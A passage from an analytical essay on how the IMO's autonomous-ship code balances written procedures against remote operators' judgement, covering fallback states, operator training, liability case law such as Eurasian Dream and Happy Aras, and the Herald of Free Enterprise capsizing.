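|---|---|---|
| Fallback states (8.4) | When the ship enters one, what it does there and how it recovers | Nothing specified |
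| Contingency plans (8.5, 11.2.4) | When to activate each plan, and its actions | How to adjust the plan |
| Human oversight (8.7) | Which tasks people and machines perform | Whether the machine is right, and when to intervene |
| Safety management (11.2) | Procedures for foreseeable modes and conditions | Whatever the master's overriding authority covers |
| Alerts (13) | Priorities, and where each alert appears | What the situation is and what to do about it |
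| Manning and watchkeeping (14) | Staffing, roles and lines of authority | How to keep a safe watch |

### Scripts for what designers can foresee

The IMO gives its fullest instructions for fallback states. Designers should define in advance, in testable form, the conditions for entering each state, the actions that follow and the way back to normal operation. They should show that each state prevents the ship's condition from getting worse and does not create an intolerable risk. If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

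For the coastal cargo ship that loses both steering pumps, this amounts to a short script. The entry condition might be "no steering available" and the response "stop the engine, drop anchor". The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, certifies both in a record that accompanies the ship's safety certificate. The same record has a table for contingency plans, with one column for the conditions that activate a plan and another for "predefined actions". So the company writes even the plan for a failed fallback state beforehand.

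Companies also have to extend their safety management systems. These should contain procedures, plans and instructions for all foreseeable modes of operation, and the company should have an internal process for checking that they work. If a separate firm runs the remote operations centre, it may have its own safety management system that supplements the shipping company's, so an operator could have two sets of procedures to follow for one fault. The centre's certificate should make clear how the two systems relate, but the IMO gives no rule for what an operator should do if the procedures conflict during an emergency.

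These provisions repeatedly cover only what somebody has thought of. The operational envelope covers "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states. Fallback states address failures and conditions identified at the design stage. Procedures cover foreseeable operating conditions, and contingency plans cover "expected" emergencies. A company could satisfy all these provisions and still have no written guidance for the thruster that knocks out the position sensors.

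The chapter on risk assessment goes somewhat further. Analysts should consider systemic hazards, and measures against them should allow for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. The IMO's definition of a systemic failure includes unforeseen interactions, so analysts are partly expected to assess what nobody has foreseen. This is impossible if taken literally, but testing may reveal some of these interactions. The test plan should take account of "incorrect and unexpected inputs", including inputs in an unexpected order or at an unexpected time. A test team that briefly lowered the voltage while the ship was holding position could discover the thruster fault without having predicted it. Simulation may form part of the tests but should not replace full-scale ones. This matters here because a simulator's electrical model might omit the connection between the thruster and the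 sensors.

Remote operators should also take part in validating the systems in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificates. This gives them a chance to find awkward procedures early. Hale and Borys would presumably approve, although they wanted revision to continue for as long as the rules are in use. The company's internal checks could support continued revision if operators report where they depart from the procedures, which the air force squadron seldom did outside the squadron.

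### Operators who are always ready

The central provision on judgement is that crew members and remote operators responsible for a ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, without risk to the outcome of the task. They should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions and override it. The override for autonomous navigation should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate in effect.

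An operator with an override button also needs to know enough to use it, so the IMO asks for "ample time" and sufficient information for the operator to understand the situation and assume responsibility. It does not specify how many seconds or minutes are ample. The condition that Rødseth and Wennersberg proposed, T_DL > T_MR, is one way to define "ample". It would require the automation to give the operator more warning time than the longest time the operator needs. A flag state that accepted their estimate of less than a minute would approve many more arrangements than one that accepted Porathe's expectation of several minutes.

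This kind of time margin works only for handovers. In a takeover, readiness depends on whether the operator was looking, and here the IMO asks that watchkeeping duties "maintain operational attentiveness". This fits poorly with the passive monitoring Rødseth and Wennersberg recommend, though a company could still defend the monitoring with their argument about uneventful screens.

"Always" is also hard to reconcile with one operator supervising several ships. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each ship needs its operator's full attention 2% of the time, independently of the others. When one of three ships needs help, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs it is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With six ships, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The real chance could be higher, because a storm or a fault at the centre can affect every ship at once.

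The IMO deals with this partly through staffing. Each ship needs its own minimum safe manning document, and a centre with several ships needs an overall plan for watchkeeping. Operators should be able to pass the alerts from a selected ship to another desk, but this helps only if someone is available to staff that desk. If a centre takes on a second ship, the flag state may have to review the assumptions on which it approved the first.

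Each ship has one human master at a time, who is responsible for it. The master may work ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. The IMO has not yet decided whether one master may be responsible for several ships. Appleton (2025), in *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee*, reported that an earlier IMO working group supported the idea in principle, but that in June 2025 the committee postponed the discussion until after the code's adoption and a period of practical experience. The decision will affect how much an operator can improvise. If each ship has its own master, an operator who wants to depart from a procedure can ask someone who knows that ship. A master responsible for six ships may be busy with another one, and may know each of them less well.

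### When no plan fits

The thruster fault shows how these provisions would work together in an unforeseen failure. When the ship loses its position sensors, it probably leaves its operational envelope and should enter a fallback state, whatever the cause. A fallback state triggered by the ship's condition can protect against causes its designers never considered, which a checklist for a particular fault can't do.

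The choice of fallback state still matters. If the designers chose to hold position with thrusters, the ship would restart the machine that caused the fault, and would have no position data to work from. In shallow enough water, dropping anchor would be safer because it doesn't depend on thrusters or position sensors. This is a good argument for the IMO's provision on independent fallback states. But designers have to judge independence without knowing which fault will occur, and two states that look independent in the design may share a power supply.

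Alerts could make the diagnosis easier or harder. The IMO recommends, where practicable, no more than one alert for each situation, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action. To give only one alert in the thruster case, the system would have to link low voltage to lost position, but designers who knew of that link would have foreseen the fault. The operator would therefore probably get two alerts. If the system hid the less urgent voltage alert to reduce them to one, the operator would lose the best clue to the cause.

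If the ship can't reach a fallback state, it should raise a further alert and the operator should activate a contingency plan. If that plan doesn't fit, the operator may adjust it, suspend operations or call on help from shore, and should be able to make every decision that safe remote operation requires. The master has overriding authority, and Rule 2 allows a departure from the collision regulations in immediate danger. The chapter on maintenance comes closest to describing what judgement involves, in a provision that qualified people should be available, on board or remotely, to monitor faults and abnormal conditions, verify their cause and correct them.

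So the code permits improvisation and makes sure that somebody is responsible for it, but contains very little on how to do it well. The IMO could have said more about preparation, for example by recommending exercises with faults that match no checklist, or displays of the kind that Vicente and Rasmussen proposed, which show when the relationships between variables break down. One could argue that a goal-based code shouldn't prescribe methods and that nobody can write instructions for a situation nobody has imagined, but this applies less to preparation than to the response itself.

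The IMO addresses silent failures, though it gives them less attention than alarms. It says that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still working within the conditions it was designed for, and that machinery should have some means of detecting malfunctions. Where these provisions succeed, they turn silent failures into alarms. For the worn engine part, a company might comply by installing the microphone that detects a change in sound. The raft is harder, because a camera that can't detect a low object in poor light generally can't detect that it has missed one. If the designers had set a visibility limit, the ship's system might detect the poor light and register that the ship was outside its design conditions.

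Software should also let an operator verify the system's behaviour at any time, but this does not oblige the operator to do so. The duties that would make an operator test a system once a watch, even when it appears to be working, are in STCW. Whether STCW applies to people ashore was one of the most disputed points in the drafting of the MASS Code.

### The dispute over the human-element chapter

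In its *Report of the MASS Working Group* (2021), the IMO noted a potential gap concerning STCW's chapter on watchkeeping. Two years later, according to Marine Link's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (2023), the Maritime Safety Committee noted a common position on training, under which STCW applied to seafarers on board an autonomous ship but not to operators or masters ashore. The MASS Code would have to set the requirements for people ashore, using STCW as a basis.

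The drafters put those requirements in a chapter on the "human element", shipping's term for the part people play in safety, and they struggled to finish it. In March 2025 Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and others, including international bodies for shipmasters and transport workers, drafted a proposal to narrow the chapter to manning and training. The proposal, *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (Council of the EU, 2025), argued that the Code's drafters had already moved the design of displays and controls to another chapter, and that labour conditions were a matter for the International Labour Organization.

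The older text listed areas in which remote operators should be competent, such as the limits of the autonomous systems, risk assessment and the dangers of relying too much on automation. The proposal replaced the list with a general requirement for suitable training, because its sponsors wanted a specialist IMO body to supply the details later. The IMO adopted similar general wording in 2026, without the warning about over-reliance. That warning was the item on the old list most relevant to silent failures, because an operator who trusts the automation too much has no reason to look for an object it hasn't reported.

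The sponsors also removed a still-unsettled provision that gave the crew on board overriding authority over remote operators on safety. They thought authority should depend on defined roles rather than location, so the final code calls for clear lines of authority. In practice the crew keep much of what the old provision gave them, because the master must be on board whenever anyone is. The seafarers' union Nautilus had argued for that rule, and Appleton counts its adoption as a success.

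The final code keeps one provision that the sponsors wanted to delete. It lets flag states count work in a remote operations centre towards the renewal of seafarers' certificates, which the sponsors argued STCW already allowed. Operators might therefore renew their certificates without going back to sea, and if many do, Porathe's concern about fading seamanship becomes more pressing.

By June 2025 the human-element chapter was the main chapter still unfinished. A working group completed it that autumn except for the link with STCW, which went to the committee's session in May 2026. At that session, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience to decide whether a remote operations centre could count as an extension of the ship's bridge or engine room. The Cook Islands complained that the draft still did not cover the human element well enough, and asked how the IMO would secure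 a fair transition for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact. The IMO reports that the committee postponed that subject to the period of practical experience that follows adoption.

Under the compromise on STCW, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level that STCW requires, but a flag state "may" consider its watchkeeping standards for work ashore, and may treat the centre as part of the bridge or machinery space so that they apply. Under the code, one flag state could therefore expect an operator ashore to test the automatic pilot every watch, while another left this to the company. For failures that raise no alarm, this optional clause may matter more than many of the firmer provisions on procedures.

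### How operators show that they are competent

An STCW qualification gives a company some evidence of how an officer handles emergencies, mostly familiar ones. To show competence in responding to emergencies, a junior navigating officer must promptly identify the type and scale of the emergency and take first actions that follow the contingency plans and suit the urgency of the situation. This is a reasonable test of rule-based behaviour in Rasmussen's sense, but it doesn't show how the same officer would cope with a fault that has no plan or no obvious type.

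The IMO's code adds training in remote operation for remote operators, with an evaluation of their knowledge and proficiency. Operators should also become familiar with the particular ship and centre and with their own emergency duties, and take part in drills. If the ship has a crew, the crew and the operators ashore should practise for emergencies and system failures together. The code does not specify how many hours any of this should take or what an examiner should look for.

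The United Kingdom has filled in some of these details. The *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025), published by its Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), describes a scheme for training and certifying operators. Candidates must already hold a suitable maritime certificate. For the operational level, they take a course of at least 40 hours, then keep watch in a remote operations centre for at least 120 hours over 15 days or more. During this time they complete a book of set tasks and take part in drills. A second course of at least 40 hours leads to the management level, with further training every five years.

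The scheme covers both procedures and judgement. It includes generic emergency checklists, but training providers must also teach candidates enough theory to "assess information and recognise appropriate actions to take". Providers may assess candidates through written or oral questions, practical tasks or simulator exercises, and must choose the method that suits each skill. A good provider could use the simulator to see how candidates reason about two alarms with one cause, while a less ambitious one might concentrate on how quickly they find the right checklist.

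Candidates are unlikely to encounter many real faults during their time on watch. If a serious fault occurred on average once every 1,000 hours (again an invented figure), a candidate's chance of encountering at least one in 120 hours would be 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The assessor needs at least 400 hours of experience as a remote operator, and the chance over 400 hours would be about 33%. Most candidates would therefore qualify without having handled a serious fault from shore, and most of their assessors wouldn't have handled one either. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition would be far from met, and drills would have to provide nearly all the practice.

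The MCA's courses aim to teach candidates to navigate and operate vessels by remote control, and their time on watch must involve an uncrewed vessel and a centre from which they can keep a navigational watch. This gives them practice in the manual skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. At Horten in Norway, by contrast, an engineer supervises the machinery of three ships with crews on board, and time spent on that job apparently wouldn't count towards the British certificate.

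Norwegian practice at Horten has put more weight on approving the operation itself, in steps as Massterly added ships. The British certificate belongs to the operator, who can take it to another employer. Approval of an operation can take account of its particular ships, screens and staffing, which a general certificate can't, but the operator's next employer can learn little about the operator from it. The MASS Code calls for both, and the MCA also requires training specific to the operator's company, centre and vessel on top of the general course. The classification society DNV publishes a voluntary competence standard for operators of remote control centres.

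International standards will take longer. The IMO plans to move from the general provisions in the present code to guidance, and then to mandatory standards for training, certification and watchkeeping. Meanwhile, it is revising all of STCW. Williams (2025), in *IMO Meeting Report*, says the review before the revision found more than 500 gaps, which concern seafaring generally, not only autonomous ships. Appleton reports that the IMO has brought the target for completing the revision forward to 2029 or 2030. That is close to the target date for a mandatory MASS Code, so a delay to the STCW revision could leave operators ashore with binding rules for their ships but not for their training.

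### Learning from the first years

The IMO wants evidence from an "experience-building phase" before it makes the code mandatory. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May 2026. The task passed to the Maritime Safety Committee's next session, on 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The committee plans to have a working group draw up a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a data repository.

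The template will determine whether regulators learn about failures outside the plans. A form that records which fallback state or contingency plan a ship activated would capture the double steering failure. It would miss a raft that an operator happened to see in time, because the ship raised no alarm and activated nothing. The ship's logs may not help either. The IMO recommends keeping them for at least 30 days, and a company that keeps them no longer could delete the evidence before anyone had a reason to examine it. Regulators would hear about such near misses only if the form had a place for them and operators were willing to report them.

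## Liability as a reason for written rules

A shipping company has to write procedures under the ISM Code, but it also has a reason of its own to write them. After an accident it may have to convince a court that it and its operators took reasonable care, and a written procedure that the operator followed looks like good evidence. The argument goes like this:

1. After a collision, a shipowner has to pay for the damage only if somebody on its side was at fault.
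2. Fault means falling short of a standard of care, so the court needs a standard to compare people's conduct with.
3. A written procedure supplies a standard, and one that the company settled on before anyone knew how the accident would turn out.
4. An operator who followed the procedure can therefore show care, and so can the company that wrote it and trained the operator to use it.

Under settled law, liability for a collision depends on fault. Carey (2024) starts from this rule in *Pushing the Limits* and asks whether the supplier, the remote operator or the shipowner would be at fault for a collision if software were navigating.

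The rest of the argument is more attractive ashore than on board, because courts have hardly any established practice against which to judge a remote operator. Suppose the coastal cargo ship with one working steering pump slows to six knots and still hits a yacht. If the procedure specifies six knots, the lawyers can argue about whether that figure was sensible. Without a procedure, they will argue about whether the operator should have chosen four, and the court will judge that choice knowing that it ended in a collision.

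Insurers and auditors have their own reasons to favour written procedures. Steamship Mutual's *Hague/Hague Visby Rules* (2002), a note from an insurer that covers shipowners against other people's claims, advised ship managers that general manuals were not enough and that each ship needed its own procedures and a crew trained in them. Auditors need something they can check. Anderson (2013), in *Managing Safety at Sea*, quotes the definition of a "non-conformity" as a situation in which objective evidence shows that a company has not met a specified requirement. Objective evidence means records, statements or measurements that someone can verify. A signed checklist easily meets that definition, while an operator's good decision leaves much less to verify. Whether audits change what companies write is a separate question.

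### What courts have made of manuals and plans

The most useful English decisions on ships' paperwork concern cargo rather than collisions. The Hague Rules, an international set of terms for carrying goods by sea, require the carrier to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. Seaworthiness covers the crew and the documents on board as well as the hull and machinery. Cargo owners have to prove that the ship was unseaworthy and that this caused their loss, and the carrier then has to prove that it was diligent. A yacht owner whose boat is hit by a cargo ship has no such contract to rely on, but "due diligence" means reasonable care and skill, so these cases are still a fair guide to how judges read a manual.

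In July 1998 a fire wrecked the car carrier *Eurasian Dream* and much of its cargo at Sharjah. It broke out while stevedores unloading the ship were refuelling some cars and jump-starting others in the same area. According to the summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the ship carried a large amount of irrelevant or obsolete documentation but no concise fire manual of its own. The judge thought the managers should have provided clear checklists for a fire. The crew did not know the hazards of carrying vehicles, and nobody used an extinguisher while the fire was small. The master had never commanded a car carrier, and according to Steamship Mutual his only preparation was a brief general induction.

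The judge held that the ship's equipment, crew and documents together made it unseaworthy. This partly supports the case for written procedures, since a short fire checklist and regular drills would have put the managers in a much stronger position. The quantity of paperwork did not help them, and neither did meeting the legal minimum. The ship had the four radios that the safety rules required, but three were in use elsewhere when the fire started, and the judge considered four too few for a car carrier.

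The judge also expected instructions of the kind the ISM Code requires, although the ship did not yet need an ISM certificate. A court might treat the MASS Code similarly even before it becomes mandatory, and a company that had ignored its provisions on human oversight would then have to explain why.

A company can't avoid these problems by writing no procedures and trusting its people. The judge in *Eurasian Dream* drew on earlier decisions in which courts had refused to let owners "leave everything to the unassisted discretion of their masters". The company had to instruct and supervise the master for the particular ship and voyage, even if he held certificates of competence.

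The *CMA CGM Libra* is a harder case for companies that do have good systems. The container ship ran aground on a shoal in May 2011 after its master left the marked channel while departing Xiamen, China. He and the second officer had written the passage plan, which sets out a ship's route and its hazards. They had failed to highlight a warning that the water outside the channel was shallower than the chart showed (*Alize 1954 v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG (The CMA CGM Libra)*, ICLR, 2021). The trial judge found that the defective plan had contributed to the master's mistake (UK Supreme Court, 2021).

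The shipowners asked the cargo owners to pay part of the cost of rescuing ship and cargo, a traditional arrangement called general average, but the cargo owners refused. According to EGA Legal's *CMA CGM LIBRA bound for the Supreme Court*, the shipowners argued on appeal that they had been diligent themselves, and that planning the passage was a matter of navigation, which they had delegated to the master and crew. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in November 2021.

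The duty of due diligence is non-delegable. A carrier may get other people to make the ship seaworthy, but if they do the work carelessly, the law treats their carelessness as the carrier's own. It therefore didn't matter whether head office had good rules for planning passages and had trained its officers in them. In a leading 1961 decision, the House of Lords had already held a carrier liable because a fitter at an independent repair yard had failed to tighten some nuts properly. A shipping company that hires a remote operations centre to write its fault-response procedures would probably also be liable if the centre wrote one carelessly.

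The timing of the mistake also matters. Under the Hague Rules, a carrier isn't liable to cargo owners for errors that its master, crew or other servants make in navigating or managing the ship, but this exception doesn't help if unseaworthiness at the start of the voyage caused the loss. A fault-response procedure exists before the ship sails, so if it is wrong, cargo owners can argue that the ship was unseaworthy from the outset. If a competent operator makes the same mistake by exercising judgement during the voyage, the carrier may be able to rely on the exception. A faulty procedure can therefore leave a company more exposed to cargo claims than a well-trained operator's mistake would, which gives companies a reason to test their procedures thoroughly and perhaps to leave out instructions they are unsure about.

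### How a company's own rules count against it

A good plan that nobody follows can also hurt a company. In *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC*, Davison (2026) had to decide whether cargo insurers owed about $1.27 million in general average after the bulk carrier *Happy Aras* ran aground in Turkey in March 2023. The master had taken over the watch at 20:00. The passage plan required him to fix the ship's position every ten minutes at first and later every thirty, but the ship's records showed no fixes. He cut a corner and then, in darkness or near-darkness, sent the lookout below to make tea, although the ship's safety management system allowed a watchkeeper to be the sole lookout only in daylight. He missed a turn at about 20:35, and at 20:58 the ship ran at full sailing speed into a peninsula nearly 280 metres high.

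The ship had an alarm that someone on the bridge had to acknowledge every few minutes. It was apparently working, and one expert suggested that the master had become so used to it that he acknowledged it without thinking.

Both experts agreed that the passage plan was imperfect, but also that the ship would not have grounded if the master had followed it, so the plan's defects made no difference to the outcome. The plan mattered mainly as a standard for judging the master. Davison compared his conduct with the plan and the company's own safety rules, and concluded that he was incompetent and not just careless that evening, which made the ship unseaworthy. The owner then had to prove that it had taken care in appointing and supervising him. It produced his certificates and mentioned good appraisals and a reference, but did not disclose the appraisals or the reference, and offered no evidence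 of supervision. Keaney and Cheung, in *Effective crew management to mitigate risks associated with unseaworthiness*, see the case as a reminder of how much evidence owners need to prove that they took such care.

The earlier case of *Eurasian Dream* was similar. The stevedores refuelled cars in a way that went against the car carrier manual of the carrier, Hyundai, but the manual was not on the ship. It showed that people in the company knew about the danger, which is worse for a defendant than having no document on the subject.

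In a remote operations centre, written rules create the most legal risk when they schedule checks for silent failures, such as the hourly comparison of vibration readings. Operators who supervise several ships will sometimes skip a check that almost never finds anything, and the logs that the MASS Code recommends keeping may show when they did. If the engine then fails, a claimant can point to the company's own rule. Without the rule, the claimant would first have to persuade the court that a careful company would have had one. So a cautious lawyer might advise a company to write down only the checks it is certain to carry out. That advice would reduce safety if it led the company to drop checks that operators perform nine times out of ten.

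Following a procedure can still be a useful defence, but a written rule protects a company only if the rule is sound, the operators know it and somebody makes sure that they use it. If the company writes a rule and does nothing more, the rule will mostly help the opposing side's case.

### When nobody made a mistake

Collin's *Unmanned ships and fault as the basis of shipowner's liability* describes a hypothetical unmanned ship that loses its connection to shore on a stormy night. Its designers meant it to reach safety by itself, but it changes course and collides with a passenger ship, killing hundreds of people. Nobody at the remote centre has obviously done anything wrong, and the operator may have followed the procedure for a lost connection exactly.

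Where the law is based on fault, this may leave victims without a claim against the owner. Collin's chapter discusses negligence in the conduct of the remote crew, in the work of ensuring that the ship was safe, and in the decision to use an unmanned ship at all. If a court accepted that sending an unmanned ship to sea was negligent in itself, no procedure would protect the owner. A court seems unlikely to find this for a ship that a flag state has examined and approved, though approval wouldn't excuse a company for sailing in conditions it knew the ship couldn't handle.

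A claim against the shipowner is more likely to succeed if it alleges negligence in preparing the ship. Carey thinks it will be impossible to find the shipowner at fault for a collision that an autonomous system caused, unless the owner failed to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy. That exception may cover many cases. The judge in *Eurasian Dream* started with a fire that stevedores had caused and worked back to the manuals, the training and the number of radios. Similarly, if an operator can prove that they followed the procedure, lawyers will scrutinise the people who wrote it, asking who decided that the ship could continue on one steering pump, or why nobody tested what a drop in voltage would do to the position sensors.

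Courts don't always have to identify the person at fault. *Autonomous Ships and the Law*, the book that contains Collin's chapter, discusses anonymous and cumulative faults. A fault is anonymous when somebody on the owner's side must have been careless but the claimant can't say who. Faults are cumulative when several people each made a mistake too small to count as negligence, but their combined conduct fell short of what the victim could expect. Both ideas suit a remote centre, because programmers, procedure writers and operators may each have contributed a little to an accident.

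In the case of the raft at dusk, the owner may not be at fault if the cameras worked to specification and no careful person would have expected such an object there. Carey expects some claimants to sue the system's supplier instead, arguing that the product was defective. Such a claim would depend more on the software than on the operator's conduct.

*Autonomous Ships and the Law* considers ships' software as a product, and its designer as the producer, under the EU's 1985 product liability directive. A new directive, which expressly includes software, replaces that one for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive also makes a defect easier to prove when the technology is very complex. But only individuals can claim under it, and not for property they use exclusively for professional purposes. An injured passenger or the owner of a private yacht could therefore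 claim, but a shipping company or most cargo owners could not. No court has yet had a chance to apply the new directive to ship software.

Product liability also gives suppliers a reason to write rules, because instructions and warnings affect whether a product is defective. Suppose a supplier warns operators in its manual not to rely on the camera to detect low objects in poor light. The warning won't help anyone find a raft, but after a collision the supplier can say that it gave a warning and that the operator should have been looking.

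### Why limits on liability weaken the argument

A shipowner who is liable can usually cap the amount it pays. Most of the world's tonnage belongs to countries that apply the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims of 1976 or its 1996 protocol, under which the cap depends mainly on the size of the ship. The cap is meant to keep shipping insurable, though it can be unfair to victims.

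Under the older law, an owner could lose the cap by failing to give instructions. Carey describes how the *Lady Gwendolen*, a ship owned by the brewer Guinness, hit an anchored vessel in thick fog on the River Mersey. The radar was on, but the master wasn't paying attention to it. The company had never instructed him in using radar, or shown him an official notice about navigating with it in poor visibility. It lost the cap because it could not prove that the collision happened without its "actual fault or privity", meaning without fault or knowledge on the part of the people who ran the company.

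The 1976 convention reversed the burden of proof, so a claimant now has to prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. Carey counts only two cases in which claimants have proved this. In one, a fishing boat's owner, who was also its skipper, set a course against the traffic in the Dover Strait and went to sleep below. In the other, the master and chief engineer deliberately sank the ship at the request of the man behind the owning company. A brewer that gave its master no radar instructions would almost certainly keep its liability cap today. In countries that apply the convention, the fear of unlimited liability is therefore a weak reason for an owner to write procedures. It is a better reason in the United States, which never joined the convention and where the cap still depends on the owner's "privity or knowledge".

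Remote centres and software suppliers may not be entitled to a cap on their liability at all. The convention protects owners, charterers, managers and operators, along with anyone for whose acts the owner is responsible. In a 2021 case about the unmanned barge *Stema Barge II*, the English Court of Appeal decided that an "operator" must have some management or control of the ship, and that supplying people to work its machinery was not enough. Carey cites the view that a remote centre would need entire control of a ship to qualify. If so, a centre that only carries out the owner's scripts would have a weaker claim to be the operator than one whose staff make the decisions. An independent centre that follows the owner's procedures closely could therefore be less likely to be blamed, but might have to pay more if a court blamed it anyway.

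The cap also applies separately to each "distinct occasion" on which claims arise. In the nineteenth-century case of the *Schwan*, which hit two vessels in quick succession, the court asked whether both accidents came from the same act of bad seamanship. They came from two mistakes, so the owner faced two caps. An owner whose ship damages two vessels because of one faulty checklist might argue that there was only one mistake. That would be harder to argue if the operator had improvised twice and got it wrong both times. Carey expects the question to get harder when one centre monitors a whole fleet.

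### Is a remote operator a master, a crew member or neither?

Whether the law treats a remote operator as a master or crew member affects who can sue the operator and whether protections written for seafarers apply. Bugra (2020) expected operators ashore to take direct control when the autonomous system failed or could not cope with a critical situation, which is much of what a master or watch officer does in an emergency. *The Shipmaster in Remote & Autonomous Operations* (Jokiranta, 2019), a master's thesis written at Kongsberg, concluded that the law could reasonably treat the chief operator of a centre as the shipmaster. The main problems Jokiranta found with this were the master's absence from the ship and the requirement of good seamanship. Jokiranta advised companies to provide enough supervision while a ship navigates autonomously, partly to make the arrangement legally acceptable.

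The MASS Code has since confirmed that a master may work ashore, but this doesn't settle the status of everyone else at the centre or the meaning of "master" and "crew" in older liability conventions.

Oil spills show why the wording matters. *When an Autonomous Ship Spills Oil, Who Is Legally Protected?* (2026), a Koç University press release from August, summarises a study that Ayşegül Buğra Şar of the university's law school published in April. The study concerns the 1992 convention on civil liability for oil pollution, which applies mainly to tankers. Under that convention, the shipowner has to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, victims generally can't sue the crew, the pilot or certain others unless that person caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it was likely.

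The convention does not list remote operators among the people it protects. It does protect the shipowner's servants, and an operator whom the shipowner employs directly has a reasonable case for counting as one. An operator who works for an independent centre has a weaker case, even if both do the same job. Buğra Şar thinks courts in different countries could reach different answers, and would prefer the IMO to settle the question without treating every kind of remote operator alike. The IMO is considering the question.

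The owner would compensate victims in any case, so the main question is whether operators should also face claims. Critics of the protection say it weakens people's incentive to be careful. Buğra Şar replies that the owner may still be able to recover money from a negligent operator, and that criminal or administrative penalties remain. Both could be hard to enforce across borders. A lawyer quoted in Lloyd's List's *Who is liable for pollution caused by remotely controlled vessels?* imagines going out for a cup of tea in Cape Town while a tanker spills oil in Singapore, and asks whether prosecutors there would ever "get to me".

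Uncertainty about liability pushes operators towards procedures. Someone who might have to answer personally for a spill, under the law of a country they have never visited, has good reason to follow the written procedure and keep a record of having done so. That reason remains even when the procedure no longer fits the fault. This is the double bind that Dekker described, with the added risk of a lawsuit.

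### Who ends up with the blame

Written procedures can also expose the operator to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447.

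A remote operator can easily be blamed for an accident that the operator had little power to prevent. The automation may hand over control only when something has already gone wrong, to a person who has been watching other ships. If the company's manual requires operators to be ready to take over at all times, almost any failed takeover breaks the rule. The operator's breach will be the easiest to prove, even though the operator did not choose the number of ships, the alarms or the staffing.

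In conventional shipping, officers and owners can already face very different consequences for the same accident. The bulk carrier *Wakashio* ran aground off Mauritius in 2020, after its master took it close to the shore so that the crew could get a phone signal. Carey reports that the master and chief officer were sentenced to 16 months in prison, while the owner asked a court to cap the claims at about $16.6 million. The officers controlled the ship and made serious mistakes, so they were not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. But the crew had been on board for months during the pandemic, some with expired contracts, which was largely beyond their control.

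A good reply to this objection is that an operator without specific rules still has to meet some standard, and it will be a vague one such as good seamanship or reasonable care. A court then decides what that standard required when it already knows the result. English judges try to guard against hindsight by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done with the knowledge available at the time, but they need evidence of what was reasonable. In *Eurasian Dream*, as Steamship Mutual points out, the judge gave little weight to the crew and stevedores who had seen the fire spread, and relied on an expert who had never examined the ship. The expert had long experience of fires on car carriers, so this may well have been right. A remote operator could still find it worrying, particularly while so few people have enough experience of remote supervision to be good expert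 witnesses.

A rule such as "If one steering pump fails, reduce speed to six knots" protects operators, because it tells them what to do and they can show that they did it. "Maintain full awareness of all ships at all times" mainly protects the company, because it tells operators very little and nobody supervising six ships could comply. For an unanticipated failure, such as a thruster disabling the position sensors, the most useful rule for the operator might be one that expressly permits leaving the checklist when it doesn't fit. The company would then find it harder to blame an operator for using that permission sensibly.

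Seafarers have described written rules both as a way to blame them and as a way to hold the company responsible. Anderson surveyed them about the ISM Code in 2001. One master complained of "thousands of pieces of paper to make sure the finger gets pointed" at some poor soul rather than at the accountant who had starved the ship of money. Another thought the code had improved matters, because using the system properly "puts the pressure back on the office". Anderson received nearly 3,000 replies to more than 70,000 questionnaires, so the survey can't establish which experience was more common. The second master's approach depends on reporting problems early. An operator who has told the company in writing that a checklist doesn't work is much harder to blame when it fails, and the company can't say it didn't know.

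## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators mostly look for causes that somebody can fix, whereas courts decide who should pay for the accident. Investigators' reports therefore go into more detail about what people noticed, which written rules they had and what they did in the time available. Three accidents on crewed ships and one involving a remotely piloted aircraft show several ways in which rules and judgement can fail.

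### *Herald of Free Enterprise*: silence taken as good news

The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its berth at Zeebrugge in Belgium at 6.05 pm on 6 March 1987 and capsized 23 minutes later. According to Commercial Motor's *Disaster at sea*, it had 459 passengers and 80 crew on board, and 193 people died. The crew had left the bow doors open, and the sea poured onto the car deck.

An assistant bosun, a member of the deck crew, was supposed to close the ferry's doors. *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, explains that the company's standing orders didn't mention them. The chief officer reported nothing to the captain, who had other things to attend to and didn't ask. Every previous captain of the ferry had used the same system, and the company's senior captain had approved it. BTW Media calls this negative reporting, meaning that the captain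 assumed there was no problem unless someone reported one.

An open bow door is a foreseen danger, but no alarm sounded, so this failure belongs in the same category as the worn engine part. A checklist also handles this kind of problem well, because the task is the same at every departure and needs no diagnosis. Somebody already had the job of closing the doors, so an instruction to close them would not have been enough. The captain needed a rule against sailing until someone had confirmed that the doors were shut, or a light on the bridge that showed it. The company had received repeated proposals for such lights.

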